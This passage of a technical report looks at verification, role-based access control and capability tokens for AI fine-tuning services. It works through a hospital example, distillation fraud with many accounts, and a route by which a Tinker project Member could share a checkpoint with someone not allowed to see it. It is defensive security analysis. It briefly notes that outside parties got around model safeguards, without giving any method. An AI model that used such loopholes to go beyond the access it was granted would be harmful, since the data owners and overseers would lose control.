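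Anthropic's rule on clients would be too strict for most fine-tuning, because many businesses adapt a model so that their own customers can talk to it. A workable version would let end users prompt an adapted model if its safeguards are intact, and restrict a model with loosened safeguards to the named team. A software company that trains adapters for 50 clinics should still need approval for that service, since the provider has verified the company but not the clinics.

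For Marlow's three tiers with training rights, the checks might look like this:

| | Identity | Affiliation | Purpose | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 2 | IAL1 for the applicant | Entry in a business register, confirmed through the organization's published contact details | One-line description | Multi-factor authentication |
| Tier 3 | IAL2 for the person responsible | Confirmation from a senior manager, reached the same way | Written purpose, compared with a few de-identified training examples | Phishing-resistant login, short-lived keys |
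| Tier 4 | IAL2 for everyone on the staff list | Employer confirms the whole list | Interview and evidence of similar past work | Hardware keys, company devices, outside audit |

Marlow does not use IAL3, which would require bringing every engineer to an agent or a supervised kiosk. Because Marlow never exports weights, it can still delete whatever an impostor trains, so the stricter check isn't worth the expense.

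### Impostors with a real company's name

Microsoft's experience with "verified publishers" illustrates the difference between identity and affiliation. Outside developers can build apps that ask Microsoft's business users for permission to do things such as read their email. Attackers had been using these requests because a user who accepts one gives the app access without a stolen password, which bypasses multi-factor authentication. Microsoft responded by adding a warning to new apps from unverified publishers and letting administrators block such apps (KrebsOnSecurity, 2021), which made verified status valuable to attackers.

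In December 2022, Microsoft discovered that impostors had joined its partner program by posing as legitimate companies. They used those accounts to get verified status for malicious apps, then tricked people, mainly in the UK and Ireland, into granting the apps access, according to Microsoft's *Threat actor consent phishing campaign abusing the verified publisher process* (2023). The attackers had set up web domains that closely resembled those of the real companies (Redmondmag, *Consent-Phishing Attack Passed Microsoft's 'Verified Publisher' Checks*, 2023).

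These companies existed, so looking them up in a register would not have exposed the fraud. Microsoft needed proof that the applicants worked for the companies they named. A provider can get this proof by contacting the company through details it finds independently, not those on the application. Requiring an email address at the company's domain helps only if the reviewer knows the real domain, since a lookalike domain can receive email too.

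Microsoft tightened its vetting afterwards, according to ITPro's *Hackers target business cloud environments by abusing Microsoft’s ‘verified publisher’ status*. Proofpoint, the security company that described the attacks, still advised organizations to let staff approve only apps from verified publishers. It also advised them to limit those apps to low-risk permissions and watch for impersonation. This advice rightly treats verification as only one layer of protection.

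In a related case the same month, Microsoft suspended the accounts of developers who had submitted malicious drivers (programs with deep access to Windows) and obtained Microsoft's signature on them. Even a provider that checks its customers carefully also has to check what they submit.

### Thousands of small accounts

Attackers can also avoid scrutiny by spreading their activity over many accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. That is an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account, which could pass for an ordinary user's traffic.

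Much of the access came through resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, and it had a commercial interest in stopping them. Three leading US developers disclosed such extraction in February 2026, according to Just Security, and OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions.

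Anthropic responded partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes most often used to set up the fraudulent accounts. Companies usually make these routes easy because students and new businesses have little paperwork. A provider that offers a group a discount or a lighter review should expect other people to claim to belong to it.

Even IAL1 would make this kind of fraud more expensive, since it is designed to limit attacks that depend on scale. Wybitul's upper estimate is $2 per check, so checking 24,000 accounts would cost the provider at most $48,000, while the attacker would have to find 24,000 usable identities. The provider of a consumer chatbot would also have to check millions of honest people, but fine-tuning has far fewer customers, so a provider can afford to check them all.

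An identity check won't expose a reseller whose own documents are valid. To catch such a reseller, the provider has to look at account behavior, as Anthropic did when it noticed accounts with shared payment methods and synchronized traffic.

### Mistakes by the provider

Honest customers can lose access because of a provider's error. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification of individual Daybreak Blue members, removed access from the affected accounts, and asked those members to apply again. It apologized, but did not say how many people the fault had affected or promise to restore their access. Its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

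Removing access was defensible if OpenAI no longer knew whether it had verified those people properly. But losing access could badly hurt a security team in the middle of an emergency. For fine-tuning, a provider could suspend new training jobs while it repeats the checks, and leave finished models running unless it has reason to suspect them.

### An order to check nationality

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them. The order applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic turned both models off for everyone.

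The government issued the order in response to a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, not because of poor verification. Anthropic disputed the danger, saying that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The order applied to only some customers, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Because it could not separate the customers it had to block from those it could still serve, it shut off access for all of them.

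A stronger identity check would not necessarily have helped, because someone can pass IAL2 with documents that don't show citizenship. Many people also reach a model through software that their employer or another company has built on it, so Anthropic would have had to rely on all those businesses to know who was behind each request. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns businesses that they might need controls on indirect use by foreign employees, contractors and affiliates, including through automated systems.

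Approving whole organizations turned out to be more practical. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 resumed the next day.

A provider of fine-tuning could prepare for such an order by recording which country each organization is registered in and keeping its customers' projects separate, so it can suspend one group without stopping the rest. Collecting every employee's nationality in advance would allow a faster response, but that information is sensitive and the order may never come.

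### Who gets shut out

Verification turns away honest people as well as attackers. An independent researcher can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, however skilled they are. A new testing firm has to wait until its registration is a year old unless it has one of the stronger proofs. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and some people lack the required ID.

Even an accurate check can reject more honest applicants than dishonest ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants are dishonest, and the check catches 8 of them but wrongly rejects 3 percent of the honest ones. It turns away about 30 honest applicants to stop 8 dishonest ones. That may be justified for a dangerous right, but it isn't justified for the right to upload 400 customer-service replies.

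Providers can reduce these burdens. Anthropic gives applicants any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of the application, and rejected applicants may try again after seven days. NIST suggests offering identity checks at places such as post offices and community centers for people without good internet access. It also recommends tracking how many people fail or abandon the process, how many ask for a decision to be corrected, and how long the correction takes. A provider that did this would learn, for example, whether its face-matching software was rejecting an unusual number of honest customers.

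OpenAI's rule that support staff can't overturn or explain a failed check falls short of this. The provider has a reason to keep some details secret, since an impostor could learn from a full explanation what to fix. But it could still name the general problem, such as an unreadable document, and let someone who did not make the original decision review it.

Another complaint is about who decides which customers get access. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers approved by the Trump administration. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the administration was choosing "company by company" with no law, process or oversight. OpenAI also said this kind of approval should not become the long-term default.

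Better appeals within a company would not fully address Trahan's complaint, because a company can apply its rules consistently while the government chooses customers for political reasons. Specialized Access raises a milder version of this concern, since the US government takes part in every review. Government knowledge is useful for checking a customer's claim of authority to attack a power grid, but much less useful for reviewing a hospital's request to adjust a learning rate. A provider should therefore reserve government review for the few rights that need it and publish the criteria for the rest.

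### Privacy

An applicant may have to give a passport and a photo of their face to a company they have never dealt with, just to get fewer refusals from a model. A thief who stole those records could impersonate the applicant elsewhere. Once a provider knows a user's legal name, it can link that name to everything the user asks. Both programs make this worse because they often keep data from customers' requests for security reasons.

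Most of these risks shrink if the provider collects less data. NIST does not require an identity check for services that need no personal information. At IAL2, it allows checks without automated face matching, such as a code sent by post, although a relative could intercept the letter. Only IAL3 requires the organization to keep a biometric sample. A provider can also record that someone passed an IAL2 check on a certain date and delete the passport scan, unless the law requires keeping it.

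For larger customers, the provider can avoid collecting most employees' identity documents. The hospital checked its employees' identities when it hired them, so it can sign them in through its own system and send Marlow a signed message giving each person's role, such as data engineer. This arrangement is called federation. Marlow then needs to verify only the hospital itself and one or two administrators.

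Federation depends on the security of the hospital's login system. An attacker who controls that system can invent employees, and the signed messages about them will look genuine. NIST's highest level for federation is meant to protect against such a compromise. Marlow can apply the same idea in tier 4 by doing its own identity check on each person on the staff list and registering their hardware key directly. A message from the hospital then isn't enough to start a training job.

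## Assigning rights through roles

Marlow made its tier 3 grant to the hospital as a whole, but only a few of the hospital's employees need to upload notes or start training jobs. The hospital can divide the grant among its staff with roles, which are named sets of rights that people hold because of their jobs. Roles can narrow a grant but never widen it. If G is the set of rights in the hospital's grant, an employee may use

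G ∩ (the rights in all of that employee's roles)

If the hospital's administrator added "export the weights" to a role, the people in that role would not gain that right, because G does not include it.

### Users, roles and sessions

In role-based access control, an organization attaches rights to roles and then puts people in the roles. NIST's *RBAC Library* lists a 1992 paper by Ferraiolo and Kuhn as the original formal model. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, start from four sets: users U, roles R, permissions P (which this report calls rights) and sessions S. Two relations connect them:

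- UA ⊆ U × R pairs each user with the roles that user holds.
- PA ⊆ P × R pairs each permission with the roles that contain it.

A session belongs to one user, who switches on some or all of her roles for as long as it lasts. During session s, she has

permissions(s) = {p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some role r switched on in s}

Users can apply least privilege by turning on only the roles they need at the time. A physician who also tests models can leave her tester role off while she works on the ward, so anyone who takes over her unlocked computer gets a physician's rights but not a tester's.

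Roles also save work. If each of the hospital's 600 physicians needed five rights, a physician role would replace 3,000 separate entries with 600 memberships and five permissions. Sandhu and colleagues cite a NIST study of 28 organizations, which found that a role's permissions change more slowly than its membership does. An organization can therefore let a junior administrator add staff to existing roles without also allowing changes to the roles' permissions.

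Sandhu and colleagues then add a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. In their example, a physician has all the permissions of a health-care provider, and a specialist has all the permissions of a physician.

Role-based access control can also include constraints on how roles are assigned and used. An organization can declare two roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody can hold both. This is now usually called static separation of duty. The standard example is a company that never lets the same person order goods and pay for them. A weaker constraint, called dynamic separation of duty, lets someone hold both roles but not activate both in the same session. Other constraints limit how many people can hold a role, or require people to hold one role before getting another.

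### Roles for the hospital

One employee who both chose the training data and approved the finished model could teach the model something harmful and then release it. An honest employee in that position might simply overlook her own mistakes. The hospital can divide the work like this:

| Role | Rights |
|---|---|
| Data curator | Read the notes, upload training examples |
| Training engineer | Start jobs, change the listed settings, write the reward function, save checkpoints |
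| Release approver | Sample unreleased checkpoints, read test results, approve or reject a checkpoint |
| Clinical user | Sample approved checkpoints |
| Account administrator | Put people in roles and remove them |

The release approver must not also be the data curator or the training engineer. A reward function shapes the model as much as examples do, so the engineer who writes it is in effect supplying training data. The curator and the engineer can be the same person, which helps a small team.

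Without a safeguard, the account administrator could choose any role for herself. Sandhu and colleagues keep the permissions to change roles in separate administrative roles. If nobody can hold both an administrative role and an ordinary one, an administrator can't use the rights she assigns.

All of these constraints work only if each person has one identity in the system. Sandhu and colleagues warn that separation fails if someone has two. A program's login can easily become a second identity. OpenAI, for example, lets customers create service accounts for programs and gives each one the project member role, which allows uploading files and starting fine-tuning jobs. An approver who holds a service account's key could use it to train a model, then approve that model from her own account.

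The hospital's data team has only three people. With static separation, two of them train models and the third approves, so nothing can go live while the third is on holiday. Dynamic separation is more flexible but gives little protection here, because someone could upload examples, sign out, and approve the result in a new session.

Sandhu and colleagues mention a compromise that suits the hospital better, in which someone may be a programmer on one project and a tester on another, but never both on the same project. The hospital is training two adapters, so Ruth can prepare the data for the summary adapter and approve the message adapter, while Omar does the reverse. They might still be too lenient with each other's work, so the third colleague should sometimes approve an adapter instead.

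A "head of data" role that inherited permissions from both the curator and the approver would undo the separation between them. Sandhu and colleagues let each organization decide whether a senior role may break an exclusion in this way. The hospital should not allow it, since a manager can supervise both jobs without having permission to do both.

Roles also don't control the order of events. Sandhu and colleagues leave sequences of operations out of their model, so Marlow has to add its own check for an approval before any clinical user can sample from a checkpoint. The approval should name the exact checkpoint, because further training produces a different model.

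### The roles that Tinker and OpenAI offer

Thinking Machines' Tinker has roles at two levels. At the organization level, an Admin manages people and every project, a Member can do training work, and a Billing Admin can see costs and pay invoices but can't see any project data or checkpoints. A Billing Admin role would have solved the problem of the hospital's billing clerk, whose permission to sample the adapted model was close to permission to read patients' notes.

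Within each project, Thinking Machines' *Data Model & Permissions* defines three more roles:

| | Manager | Member | Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample checkpoints saved for that purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| See training runs and training checkpoints | Yes | Yes | No |
| Start training and save checkpoints | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copy checkpoints to another project | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delete checkpoints | Yes | No | No |
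| Add people to the project | Yes | No | No |

The Sampler role is narrow. Tinker saves one kind of checkpoint for sampling and another for training, and the training checkpoint also stores what the training process needs to resume. A Sampler can use sampling checkpoints but can't see training checkpoints or how anyone trained the model. The download command also doesn't accept sampling checkpoints, according to Thinking Machines' *tinker checkpoint*. The role would suit the software that shows draft summaries to physicians. But it hides only the records of training, so someone who can prompt the model may still get it to repeat its training data, as Ronaghi and colleagues did.

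Two other choices make access wider than a customer might expect. First, when someone has several grants on the same project, the most permissive one wins. Suppose the hospital makes Omar a Sampler so he can test an adapter but not train it. If Omar's team already has the Member role on that project, he can train it anyway. The rule's effects are easy to predict, since a new grant never takes anything away, but the hospital can't use a narrow role to restrict someone.

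Second, every organization starts with a Default project in which all its members have the Member role. If Ruth starts a training session and forgets to name a project, the session goes there, and everyone in the hospital's Tinker organization can read the resulting checkpoints. This is the opposite of a fail-safe default. Thinking Machines' remedy is to make the Default project read-only, so that a session that names no project fails with an error.

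OpenAI has preset roles and lets customers create their own. It advises customers to separate duties, but its preset project member role and the "Model Engineer" role in its custom examples each allow someone to upload files and start fine-tuning jobs. A customer could put the two permissions in separate roles, but anyone who held both roles would still have both permissions. OpenAI is stricter about API keys, since a request made with a key succeeds only if both the key and the user's project role include the permission.

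Neither company's guide to roles describes a way to make two roles mutually exclusive or a permission to approve a model for release. The nearest equivalent is to train in one project and then make the checkpoint available in a second project that the ward uses. According to OpenAI's *Checkpoints*, only organization owners with an administrator's key can do this, and Microsoft's *Create a checkpoint permission* describes the same operation with the same kind of key. But an OpenAI owner can also upload files and start training jobs. In Tinker, copying a checkpoint between projects requires at least the Member role in both, and Members can train. On either service, whoever releases a model could also have supplied its data, so the hospital would have to keep these duties separate through its own software or by agreement among its staff.

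### Copying a checkpoint out of its project

Tinker's rules let a Member share a checkpoint that she isn't allowed to share. This is a reading of the published rules, and nobody has reported an incident. Suppose Lena is a Member of the discharge-summary project, and Carl belongs to the hospital's organization but has no access to that project. Lena can't add Carl, because only a Manager or an organization Admin can do that. But she can take another route:

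1. Lena creates a new project, which Members may do by default, and automatically becomes its Manager.
2. She copies the checkpoint into the new project. This takes at least the Member role in both projects, and she has it.
3. As Manager of the new project, she adds Carl.

The copy has no link to the original, so if the Manager of the first project later removes Lena, she and Carl can still use the copy.

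Thinking Machines designed copying partly to let people share work with chosen colleagues, and its documentation recommends it for moving that work out of the Default project. This is reasonable for a research team adapting public models, where convenience matters more than secrecy. But for a hospital whose adapters may contain traces of patients' notes, it means any Member of a project can in practice decide who uses its models.

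An organization can limit project creation to Admins, but Lena could still copy the checkpoint to the Default project, where she is also a Member, and Carl could read it there without anyone adding him. The hospital would also need to close the Default project, then check every other project in which Lena is a Manager or Member.

The documentation is also unclear about how widely a checkpoint can be shared. *Data Model & Permissions* rules out sharing a single checkpoint or making a project public. But Thinking Machines' *RestClient*, a reference for programmers, includes a command that lets only the owner of a training run make one of its checkpoints public. A hospital would want to know which is right before training on confidential data.

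### Whether a right can leak

Lena's route is short enough to find by hand, but a larger system might allow one with fifty steps. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether a computer could find every such route. Their model combines an access matrix with a fixed set of commands that can change it. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a series of simple operations, each of which adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not contain it. A system is unsafe for that right if some sequence of commands can make it leak.

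This definition can miss a problem when people can make copies. Carl gains a right over the copy, which is a separate object in the matrix, but never over the original checkpoint. To detect this, the hospital has to define a right tied to a model's contents, such as "sample a model trained on the ward's notes", and treat copying as passing on that right. It can then check whether Carl could ever get that right, which he could under Tinker's default rules.

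The answer also depends on whom the hospital trusts. A Manager can always add Carl, so a test that included Managers would find a leak in any useful system. Harrison and colleagues therefore remove trusted people from the matrix before testing for leaks. With the Managers removed, Lena can still pass the right to Carl. If the hospital also trusts Lena and the project's other Members, it can remove them too, and the leak disappears.

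Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every possible set of commands. To prove this, they built a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can carry out any algorithm. The machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time.

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. The first subject owns the second, the second owns the third, and so on, which keeps the cells in order.
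2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. The subject for the cell that the machine is reading also holds a right representing the machine's current state.
3. Each command makes one move. It checks for a particular state and symbol, deletes those rights and adds the new ones. If the machine reaches the end of the tape, the command creates another subject.

The right that represents the machine's final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict, for every machine, whether it will reach its final state. An algorithm that could detect every leak could make that prediction, so no such algorithm can exist.

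Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors elsewhere in the original paper, but this result still holds. They also questioned its definition of a leak, which includes deleting someone's right and then restoring it. They preferred to ask whether a right can enter a cell that lacked it at the start, and proved that this is undecidable too, even for one named person and one named object. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* adds that the problem remains undecidable in systems that never delete anything.

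A provider can still run into this problem when checking only its own system, because Harrison and colleagues also showed that for one particular set of commands, no algorithm can answer the question from every starting matrix. But a provider can choose a set of commands that can be checked. For example, the question is decidable if each command performs only one operation, though that is too restrictive for Tinker, where creating a project also makes someone its Manager. The question is also decidable if nobody can create new subjects or objects, but the calculation might take impractically long. A better approach is to choose rules that are easy to analyze. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system that a computer could check in time proportional to the system's size.

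Tripunitara and Li give an example of how a check can succeed. Alice owns a file, and the only command that gives anyone permission to read a file requires the giver to have that permission already. Nobody has it at the start, so nobody can get it, no matter how many files and users Alice creates.

Marlow could make its rules checkable in the same way:

- A copy of a checkpoint keeps the original's list of permitted users and its managers.
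- Only a manager can add someone to the list.
- Only a manager can appoint another manager.

Suppose the hospital trusts the managers and removes them from the matrix. Only a manager can now add a user or appoint another manager, so with them removed, nobody new can ever get access. Lena may create as many projects and copies as she likes, because creating a project no longer gives her control over the list. Her colleagues would have to ask a manager before sharing an experiment, which is less convenient.

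The check covers only what happens inside Marlow's system. Lena could still paste a summary into an email, as she could with any document she is allowed to read.

### Models trained on confidential documents

A list that travels with every copy protects patients only if the right people were on it to begin with. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the Microsoft paper behind the hospital's decision to train two separate adapters, give the rule for choosing who may use a model. A person may use it only if that person may read every confidential document in its training data. If D is the set of those documents, then

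permitted users = the intersection of the access lists of all documents in D

Suppose the hospital has three documents and three employees:

| | Physician | Pharmacist | Psychiatrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment guide | May read | May read | May read |
| Ward notes | May read | May read | |
| Psychiatric notes | | | May read |

If the hospital trained one model on all three documents, nobody could use it. It has to choose between more documents and more users:

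| Training data | Who may use the model | Documents × users |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment guide | All three | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Treatment guide and ward notes | Physician, pharmacist | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Treatment guide and psychiatric notes | Psychiatrist | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| All three documents | Nobody | 3 × 0 = 0 |

Bhatt and colleagues suggest choosing the largest product when an administrator has no preference, which here means the guide and the ward notes. Finding it can take too long in a big organization, so they propose a shortcut. For each distinct access list, the software treats the listed users as a group, collects the documents they may all read, and adds anyone else who may read all of those documents. It then keeps the group with the largest product. This tends to work because companies often use the same few lists for many documents. Microsoft uses a method based on this idea in Copilot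 Tuning, which lets companies fine-tune models on their own files.

The choice with the largest product isn't always the most useful. If the psychiatrist spends hours a day on summaries and the other two hardly write any, choosing the third row might help the hospital most. Bhatt and colleagues suggest giving some users or documents more weight.

They insist on a strict rule because they think the alternatives offer only partial protection. A filter on the model's answers can't detect whether a sentence came from a document the user isn't allowed to read. Differential privacy, which adds randomness to training so that no single record has much influence, is designed to hide individual records. But a company secret may appear across hundreds of related records, and hiding them all would take so much randomness that the model would no longer be useful.

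The hospital can still allow carefully de-identified notes by treating the cleaned copy as a new document with a longer access list and applying the same rule to it, but someone has to decide how long that list should be.

The rule also applies to the people who test the model. The hospital's release approver must be cleared for all the notes, because sampling a checkpoint could reveal them. Marlow's safety reviewer needs the same clearance, unless Marlow tests the model with software and nobody reads the answers.

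### Too many roles

Roles are easy to manage only when there are few. Suppose the hospital expands to 30 wards with two adapters each, and physicians may use only their own ward's adapters. The hospital then needs 60 versions of the clinical user role. If the other four roles must also be separate for each adapter, the total is 300. This problem is called role explosion. Sandhu and colleagues noted in 1996 that large systems could have hundreds or thousands of roles, and called managing them "a formidable task".

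Tinker's projects reduce the problem by letting customers use the same three roles in every project and grant a role to a whole team at once. The hospital would still need 60 projects, and someone would have to keep each one's membership up to date. Customers could instead create a few very broad roles, but that is how cloud accounts end up with far more rights than they use.

Attribute-based access control replaces many of these roles with rules about the properties of users and objects. One rule could cover all 60 clinical user roles. A person may sample an adapter if:

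- the person's job is physician
- the person's ward is the adapter's ward
- the person may read every document in the adapter's training data
- the hospital's grant has not expired

When a physician changes wards, the personnel office updates one field and her access changes with it.

Granting access by rule rather than by role makes it harder to review. An auditor can see who holds a role by looking at a list of members, but has to test a rule against every employee to find out who satisfies it, and the answer may be different the next day. If a rule grants access by ward, the personnel clerk who edits the "ward" field also controls access to patients' data, perhaps without realizing it. A typing error could let a physician use the wrong ward's model.

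An organization can also combine the two methods by using attributes to assign roles. ORBIT Lab's reading list includes a 2002 paper by Al-Kahtani and Sandhu on this approach. The hospital could assign its 600 physicians their role this way and continue to appoint data curators, training engineers and release approvers by name. Few people hold those three roles, and the hospital needs to be certain that nobody both supplies a model's data and approves its release.

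## Delegating rights through capability tokens

A role gives Ruth the same rights all day. She may read several sets of notes in a week, but each training job she starts needs only one of them. If the job runs with all of Ruth's rights, a bug in its code or a malicious software library could expose the other sets. Ruth can instead give the job only the rights it needs by using capability tokens, which are unforgeable tickets that offer an alternative to access control lists.

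### A reference that carries permission

Two researchers at MIT proposed capabilities in 1966, for computers that ran many people's programs at once. In their design, every computation has its own list of capabilities. Each entry points to an object, such as a section of memory, and specifies whether the computation may read it, write to it, or run it as a program. The supervisor keeps the list, so a program can't add an entry on its own.

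For the hospital's training job, the list might look like this:

| Position | Object | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discharge notes | Read |
| 2 | Original weights | Read |
| 3 | New checkpoint | Read, write |

A program refers to an object by its position in the program's capability list, so the job can request the fortieth word of item 1. It can't request the psychiatric notes, because they aren't on its list and it has no other way to name them. With an access control list, any program could name the psychiatric notes, and the system would have to check and refuse the request.

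### The confused deputy

Trouble can start when a program gets the name of an object from one place and the permission to use it from another. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives a "nearly true" example from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept its Fortran compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
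2. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to record which language features people used, in a file called STAT in the same directory. It therefore gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX.
3. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL.
4. A user learned that name and gave BILL as the file for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

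The user had no right to change BILL, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources and couldn't keep them separate.

The obvious fixes don't work well. Making the compiler refuse to write to any file in SYSX would block users who had good reasons to write there. Making it refuse only BILL would leave other sensitive files in the directory unprotected, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever Tymshare added another. Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission.

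Tymshare's engineers added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use for each request, but some programs soon needed more than two. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for STAT, and the user would supply another for the debugging file. The user couldn't supply a capability for BILL without already having one. Hardy had a commercial interest in this solution because he worked for Key Logic, which made a capability-based operating system called KeyKOS, but the flaw he describes is real regardless of which remedy a company chooses.

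A training service can make the same mistake. Suppose Marlow's service can read every customer's uploads and write to their checkpoints, because it runs jobs for all of them. The retailer submits a job and names the hospital's discharge notes as its training data. If the service opens the file with its own permission, the retailer gets an adapter trained on patients' records and can prompt it for their contents. Researchers found a related weakness in Google's Vertex AI, where custom training jobs ran with broader rights than the people who started them.

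Marlow could prevent this with an access control list by checking the retailer's rights as well as the service's. But a job request may name a training file, a test file, a starting checkpoint and a place to save the result. Marlow's programmers would have to remember to include the check for all four, and for every field they added later. If they forgot it for the save location, the retailer could overwrite the hospital's approved model.

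With capability tokens, the retailer has to attach a token for each object in its request, and it has none for the hospital's notes. The service uses the retailer's tokens for the retailer's files and its own token for its own logs. Programmers can still undo this protection by writing a service that tries every token it holds until one works, which makes the service a confused deputy again.

### Three disputed beliefs about capabilities

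*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) rejects the view, suggested by the access matrix, that access control lists and capabilities are two ways of storing the same table. It also rejects two other common beliefs, that capability systems can't stop rights from spreading and that nobody can take a capability back.

Miller and colleagues argue that the access matrix shows who holds which rights at one moment but leaves out how those rights change. In a typical access-list system, a user can share a file only if she can edit its list, which usually lets her change everyone else's access too. In a capability system, she can pass on a right she holds without gaining power over anyone else's. She can also give each running program its own small set of rights. Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that treated individual running programs as separate subjects.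 Most gave a program all the rights of the user's account, which makes least privilege very hard to achieve.

In most capability systems that researchers have built, one program can pass a capability to another only if it already holds a capability to send that program messages. Without this restriction, holders could pass capabilities to anyone, which would be dangerous. If no chain of capabilities connects two groups of programs at the start, the programs can't create one by passing capabilities. A provider can therefore confine a training job by giving it no capability that gives access to anything outside it.

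The best-known argument against delegating rights through capabilities dates from 1984, when Boebert described a system with a secret level and a public level. A program at the public level stores its capability to write public files inside a public file. A program at the secret level may read public files, so it picks up the capability and uses it to copy secrets into public files. Miller and colleagues accept that this attack works if a capability is just a string of bits stored like any other data. Most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so they can let the secret program read public data without letting it pick up capabilities.

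**Revocation.** Nobody can delete a capability from Carl's list. Lena can plan ahead, though, by giving Carl a capability to a small forwarding program instead of to the checkpoint. The program passes Carl's requests on until Lena tells it to stop. Carl still has his capability after that, but it no longer gives him access to the checkpoint. If he has given copies to other people, theirs stop working too. Redell described this technique in 1974.

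These arguments didn't persuade everyone. Miller (2003) told a mailing list in *Notice of New Thread* that the Usenix Security conference had rejected the paper. Frantz (2015), in a mailing-list message also titled *Capability Myths Demolished*, quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper "cheats a bit". Leichter wrote that whenever someone names a thing that lists can do and capabilities can't, the paper extends the capability model. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, fault the method behind earlier proofs that capabilities couldn't support revocation or confinement. Those proofs looked only at who held which rights, and ignored what programs such as Lena's forwarder do with those rights.

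Miller and Shapiro are right about systems in which one operating system controls every program. Leichter's complaint is stronger on the internet, where a token is a string of bits that anyone can paste into an email. Boebert's attack works on such tokens. A provider that uses them can't control who receives a copy, so it has to restrict what a copy can do and who can use it.

### A token for one fine-tuning job

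*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) describes a token for delegating rights. A macaroon is a list of restrictions, called caveats, followed by a signature that makes the list tamper-evident. Any holder can add a caveat, but nobody can remove one.

The signature comes from a keyed hash. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short, fixed-length string, and nobody can feasibly recover the message from the string. A keyed hash, written here as H(key, message), also takes a secret key, so only someone with the key can compute the right string.

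Suppose Marlow wants to let the security company run one training job on its 2,000 practice tasks. Marlow picks a secret key K, which it never shares, and gives the token a number. Marlow hashes the number with K to get the first signature, s₀, then hashes each caveat in turn, using the previous signature as the key.

| | Text in the token | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| | Token number 7401 | s₀ = H(K, number) |
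| 1 | Start one fine-tuning job | s₁ = H(s₀, caveat 1) |
| 2 | Base model is Marlow's current model | s₂ = H(s₁, caveat 2) |
| 3 | Dataset hash is 9f3c… | s₃ = H(s₂, caveat 3) |
| 4 | Adapter size is at most 16 | s₄ = H(s₃, caveat 4) |
| 5 | Learning rate is at most 0.00005 | s₅ = H(s₄, caveat 5) |
| 6 | Training tokens are at most 320 million | s₆ = H(s₅, caveat 6) |
| 7 | Time is before 09:00 on 14 March | s₇ = H(s₆, caveat 7) |
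| 8 | Caller signs in with a hardware key registered to the company's staff list | s₈ = H(s₇, caveat 8) |

(The training tokens in caveat 6 are pieces of text, unrelated to capability tokens.) Marlow issues the token on 7 March, so it lasts seven days. The company receives the number, the eight caveats and s₈, but not K or the earlier signatures.

The dataset hash in caveat 3 is a fingerprint of the file of practice tasks. If anyone changes the file after Marlow has approved it, the fingerprint changes and the job won't start. The hash doesn't cover the company's reward function, which runs on the company's own machines.

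When the company submits a job, Marlow looks up the key for token 7401 and recomputes the chain from s₀. If the result matches the s₈ in the token, the caveats are genuine. Marlow then checks the request against each caveat. A job with an adapter size of 32 would fail at caveat 4, even though the company's tier allows 64.

The limits make the job predictable but don't make it safe, so Marlow still has to test the finished model, as it does for every tier 4 checkpoint.

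Enforcing caveat 1 also takes more than a signature, because a hash chain doesn't record whether a token has been used and the company could send the same one twice. Marlow therefore has to record the use of token 7401 and reject it if it is sent again. Enforcing the limit on training tokens similarly requires a running count during the job.

### Narrowing the token for a contractor

The company hires a contractor, Dana, to run the job on a tenth of the tasks first. To give her less than the token allows, it adds four caveats of its own, starting from s₈.

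| | Text added by the company | Signature |
|---|---|---|
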